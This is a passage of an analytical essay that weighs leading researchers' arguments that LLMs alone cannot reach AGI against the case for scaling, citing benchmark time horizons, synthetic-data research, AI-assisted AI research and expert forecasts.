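However, evolution can't have passed on very much information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, or roughly 750 megabytes in total. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up thousands of times as much storage. So evolution probably gave people a good way of learning and a few useful biases, rather than a large store of knowledge. This supports the sceptic, because if people start life with a better learning method than models have, training models on more text may only partly make up for the difference.

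### LeCun and the physical world

LeCun, who left Meta to found AMI Labs, objects mainly to what LLMs learn from and secondarily to their inefficiency. He repeated his case in Seoul on 12 October 2026 to an audience interested in industrial AI. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports him saying that LLMs do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports his view that the next breakthrough will come from systems that can understand, predict and act in the physical world, rather than from ever-larger language models.

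A world model predicts what will happen next, given the present situation and an action. With one, a system can try out several actions internally and carry out the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. LeCun wants to train such models with the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). In simplified form, it minimises

$$L = \lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the present scene, $a$ is an action and $y$ is the later scene. The encoder $E$ turns each scene into a short list of numbers, and the predictor $P$ has to predict the second list from the first. Suppose a hand pushes a glass off a table. A model that generates video has to produce the position of every splinter, which nobody could know in advance. JEPA can leave out the splinters if its numbers represent only that the glass will be on the floor in pieces.

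If the encoder gave every scene the same numbers, the loss would be zero and the system would have learned nothing, so the method's designers need extra measures to prevent this. They have had some success. Transformer describes a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 that moved unfamiliar objects on command, but says that planning with such models works only for fairly short, specific tasks for now.

LeCun also compares a child's experience with a model's. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives his figures. An LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and about 2 megabytes a second reach the brain from the eyes:

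$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\ \text{MB} \approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

So a small child has already taken in more data than the model, nearly all of it from watching the world.

Raw bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. One second of looking at a wall is much like the next, and JEPA itself is based on the idea that a learner should discard most visual detail. Children born blind get none of this visual data and still grow up intelligent. They do have touch, hearing and movement, so their case counts against the argument from bytes but not against LeCun's view that children learn by interacting with the physical world.

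The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the sceptic's premise that people learn from little data. If a child needs 115 terabytes to reach the age of four, LeCun's argument instead supports the conclusion that LLMs have had the wrong kind of data. Developers can partly address that within the existing method by training on images and video, as they already do.

Recent results make LeCun's broad claim that LLMs can't predict the consequences of actions look too strong. Astra worked out what its actions did in unfamiliar games, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a robotics simulation. Neither test involved real objects, which slip and break in ways that coloured cells on a grid don't, so his narrower claim about the physical world remains open.

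### Errors that multiply

Since 2023 LeCun has also argued that LLMs must fail at long tasks because they produce one token after another. If each step has an independent chance $e$ of an error that ruins the result, the chance of success after $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n$$

If a model makes an error on 1% of steps, it completes only 37% of 100-step tasks. The success rate is much higher if the model notices and repairs most of its errors.

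| Share of errors corrected | Success after 100 steps | Success after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Even with correction, the problem returns once tasks get ten times longer. People have the same problem, since they also make mistakes and can't finish arbitrarily long projects without checking their work. The formula applies to any worker with a constant rate of uncorrected errors. It shows a limit specific to LLMs only if their rate can't keep falling.

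It also treats all errors alike. Choosing a slightly odd word rarely ruins an answer, and a coding agent can often use a failed test to find the exact line to repair. A model has much less chance to correct a mistake that stays hidden for weeks, such as bad advice about a business plan.

METR's time horizons show how the rate of uncorrected errors has changed. If the risk of failure is the same at every step, a model succeeds half the time on tasks that are $\ln 2 / e$ steps long, where $e$ is the rate of uncorrected errors per step. At an error rate of 1%, that is about 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length.

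| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but he treats the failure rate as fixed, and it has fallen very quickly. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew about 200-fold, so under this simple formula the risk of failure per minute of work fell by a factor of about 200. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months over the whole period since 2019.

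METR warns against reading too much into the newest values, because its current tasks are too short to measure reliably above 16 hours. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent models' figures from the January table by up to 20%. Most of the tasks involve software and have a result that a program can check, so a model can find its own errors more easily than in much other work.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80% of tasks that take a person 5.2 hours, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. These estimates may be too high, since METR found in 2025 that horizons at 80% reliability were about a fifth as long as those at 50%, which would make the model's 80% horizon roughly 3 hours. The shorter horizons matter most to an employer who can't check the results.

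### Sutton and learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, argues in Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that LLMs have no goal. This objection would apply even to a model that never made mistakes. Sutton accepts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction doesn't change the tokens that arrive.

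Without a goal, Sutton continues, a model in use has nothing to check its statements against. A squirrel that jumps for a branch finds out immediately whether it judged the distance correctly. A chatbot has learned what people wrote in similar situations, but it has no way to find out from an ordinary conversation whether its reply was right. Because Sutton says knowledge has to be about something the learner can test, he rejects the common view that imitation gives a model useful starting knowledge to improve through experience.

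Patel replied that a model will predict what a user is likely to say next if asked. Sutton answered that the model would not be surprised if the prediction failed, and would not change as a result. This is true of the model's weights, but much less true of what happens within a task. When Astra could write programs in one of ARC-AGI-3's games, it compared its predictions with what happened and revised them. Sutton can still object that the revisions disappear with the context window.

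Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also gives a model something like a goal. Sutton concedes this for mathematics, where a system can aim to find a proof, but he says a proof only works out the consequences of assumptions, whereas people have to learn about the physical world by acting in it. Software resembles mathematics in that a program either passes its tests or doesn't, but it also resembles the physical world, because an agent working on a large system has to experiment to learn how the system behaves.

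Sutton's account of human learning is more doubtful. He told Patel that imitation plays almost no part in how animals learn, and that one shouldn't base a theory on school because it is an exception. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. It may be small compared with everything a squirrel can do, but engineering and medicine depend on it, and most definitions of AGI emphasise abilities of that kind.

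Sutton's strongest evidence is historical. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that methods which build human knowledge into AI systems eventually lose to general methods that can use more computation. Supporters of LLMs cite the essay because LLMs improve with more computation. Sutton points out that LLMs also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Even if that happens, an LLM might be a good starting point for such a system. Sutton answered that starting with human knowledge need do no harm in principle, but that in practice researchers have always become attached to it and lost to those using more general methods.

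In August 2026 he extended the argument to synthetic data, which is training text that models produce. According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data*, he argues that the world is always far larger than anyone's model of it, so every simulation leaves most of it out, and that someone has to choose what to simulate. The best-known reply is from Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, who compares LLMs to ghosts distilled from human writing rather than animals that grow through experience. He thinks improving them is a legitimate approach.

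Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, wants to build a mind with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units. If he is right, his own work counts against the premise about fixes, because the method changes how a network trains and there is no obvious reason it couldn't be applied to LLMs.

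Sequoia Capital also says he thinks LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence, while The Next Web reports that he said this about language. Either way, a quarter of intelligence sounds more like a component than a dead end.

### Chollet, Marcus and the use of symbols

In the TechRadar article *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, published in October 2026, Afifi-Sabet (2026) quotes and comments on Chollet's remark that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Chollet made the remark on a podcast in 2024, before any reasoning model came out. He complained that companies had stopped publishing their research and that LLMs were drawing attention away from other ideas. This complaint is about how researchers spend their time, so it could be true even if LLMs turned out to be enough to reach AGI.

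Chollet's technical argument is that an LLM resembles a large store of small programs collected from human text during training. Given a prompt, it retrieves one program or blends several. Solving a truly new problem requires writing a new program, which for Chollet means searching through combinations of simple operations. He still expects neural networks to play a part by suggesting where to search.

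Frontier models have since come close to the maximum score on Chollet's own tests. Retrieval alone can't easily explain this unless their makers trained them on very similar games. Chollet's measure of intelligence also depends on how much a model has practised. OpenAI doesn't disclose this for Astra, so his case now depends largely on information that outsiders can't check.

Gary Marcus wants AI to combine neural networks with symbols, such as the variables and rules of a computer program. He says he wrote in 1998 that neural networks have problems with cases unlike their training data, and he thinks this is still true. R&D World reports his view that the mind consists of different parts that work in different ways, so a single method of predicting sequences can't reproduce it. As an example of how these systems fail, he cites image generators that can't label the parts of an elephant.

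Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, on the day of the model's release, that it appeared to be a genuine advance. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the games it played. He thought the key unknown was how robust this ability is, and he expected Astra to do best where a program can check the answer.

Astra's notes only partly vindicate Marcus. They support his claim that explicit symbols help, but nobody reported that OpenAI had built a separate symbolic system into the model. If training an LLM produced this behaviour, developers may not need the hybrid design he recommends. Marcus could answer that a model which writes programs and runs them on an ordinary computer is already a hybrid. Whether that answer succeeds depends on what counts as an LLM.

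He has also made claims specific enough to test. On 3 September he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had completed any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Three days later he estimated that Astra might complete one or two of them, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI*.

### Sutskever's missing ingredient

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, helped to establish that larger networks do better, but he doubts that scale is enough. Transformer quotes him as calling 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and saying that the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

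Sutskever explained the doubt to Patel in November 2025 by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does almost as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are a more extreme version of the first. He said they generalise dramatically worse than people, which would explain why they do so well on tests but still make basic mistakes at work.

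In the same interview he said that humans don't fit the usual idea of AGI, because they lack most knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He would rather build something like a very gifted teenager, who knows little at first but can learn any job, and he thought this was 5 to 20 years away. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. More good benchmark results are therefore consistent with his view, but evidence that a model needs much less practice than before to master a new field would refute it.

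Sutskever said that AI will one day do everything people can do, in a speech that TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder Ilya Sutskever* republished in September 2026.

In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported a rumour that SSI had a language model that updates its weights while reading a document. The report relies on unnamed experts and an investor's remark that a launch was near, and it contains no measurements. If the rumour were true, this model from one of the sceptics' companies would be a counterexample to the premise about fixes, because an LLM that updates its weights is still an LLM.

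### The case for more scale and reinforcement learning

Amodei set out his view in a 2017 document, where he argued that clever new methods matter less than a few general ingredients, mainly the amount of computation, the amount and quality of data, and a training objective that keeps producing gains as computation and data increase. Text prediction was one such objective. He told Patel in February that reinforcement learning is proving to be another, with gains that follow a similar pattern. He also said that training on a broad enough range of tasks should produce abilities that carry over to other tasks, as happened when developers moved from narrow collections of text to the whole web.

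Greg Brockman makes a similar case for OpenAI. In remarks that R&D World reported earlier in 2026, he said that better pretraining makes every later step easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes when it tries out ideas. This could matter for reinforcement learning, which needs some successful attempts to reward. For example, a model that solves a problem in only 0.1% of attempts will usually fail 100 times in a row. If better pretraining raises that rate to 5%, the model will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts ($1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$), and training can build on the successes.

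Brockman said at the time that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected it within a couple of years. He predicted that it would still be uneven, but able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer. By September he thought AGI had arrived. OpenAI's models had improved a great deal in between, but he never said what the missing 20 to 30% was, so nobody can check whether Astra added it.

The best evidence for this side is that the top models' capability scores and time horizons have kept rising. A Transformer article about people betting against scaling says there is little hard evidence that it will soon stop working. Sceptics have also predicted its end before. Marcus says scaling is an observed pattern, like Moore's Law, which eventually failed. He is right that no law guarantees further progress, but this doesn't show when progress will stop.

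Developers could run out of human-written text for training language models. Epoch AI, according to The Next Web, estimates the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expects developers to use it up sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers already add large amounts of synthetic text to their training data. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a collection of about 10 trillion.

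Research on training models with synthetic data has produced mixed results. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models get worse when each generation trains on the output of the last. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that this happens when developers replace human data with synthetic data, but not when they add synthetic data to the human data. Synthetic data are safest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and discard the wrong ones. This evidence supports Brockman and Amodei's expectations more for fields with checkable answers than for other work.

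Continued progress doesn't directly refute the sceptic's premise about learning, because developers could keep raising scores by adding more practice in more fields, as Sutskever's first student does. ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant evidence because its games are unfamiliar, and the best models now need fewer actions in them than the median successful player.

### AI systems that do AI research

LLMs could also lead to AGI by helping to invent whatever replaces them. Someone who accepts all four steps of the sceptic's argument can still believe this, because a tool doesn't have to be generally intelligent to help researchers build something that is.

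The developers' own figures suggest that models already do much of the work of developing AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Amodei wrote that month that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry".

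These companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. Claude does that work under human supervision. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

A large share of the work also brings a smaller gain in speed than one might expect. If AI made a share $s$ of the work instantaneous and people did the rest as before, research would go faster by a factor of

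$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Automating 26% of the work makes research only 1.35 times faster. Making it ten times faster requires automating 90%, and beyond that the last few percent add more speed than everything before them. Waiting for experiments to finish is part of the work that remains, so a shortage of chips could hold back research even if models wrote all the code.

In an independent check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that writing code is a poor measure of progress in research, because judging whether a result means anything is a separate skill.

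LLMs are in some ways well suited to searching for better learning methods. An LLM agent can train a small network, measure exactly how quickly it learns, and try again. Research on learning over months is harder to automate because a fair test may itself take months. A simulated workplace could run much faster than a real one, but Sutton would expect it to leave out most of what matters.

A paper by more than 20 researchers, which Exame reported on in September 2026, mentions tentative extrapolations that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If that happened, whether LLMs can learn as people do would matter much less, because researchers could use LLMs to build systems that can.

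### What experts expect

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) panel on the future of AI research published the results of the survey that sceptics cite most often. Of the 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The survey question was only whether current methods are enough by themselves, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI to be an LLM with one important addition. "Current AI approaches" also means something different now, because most of the growth in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks came after the survey. The survey is good evidence that most of these researchers doubted in 2025 that scaling alone would lead to AGI, but it is weak evidence for the wider claim that LLMs cannot lead there.

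In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts whether and when AGI will arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which reports the results, defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it does come, the median expert expects it by 2050. A group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave 2047. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

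These forecasts don't depend on which method produces the progress, so they aren't evidence for or against LLMs leading to AGI. The institute also says recent benchmark results suggest that the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Even forecasters who follow the field full-time disagree. In November 2026, the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the chance that AI progress will accelerate so sharply that AI systems surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

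Erdil also made predictions for 2027 that bear on LeCun's and Chollet's doubts. He expects AI systems that can beat any video game on Steam, a store with games of almost every kind, and AI-controlled robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Folding laundry would test whether AI can handle the physical world, though if the robot relied on a separate world model, LeCun could fairly say the result supports his view.
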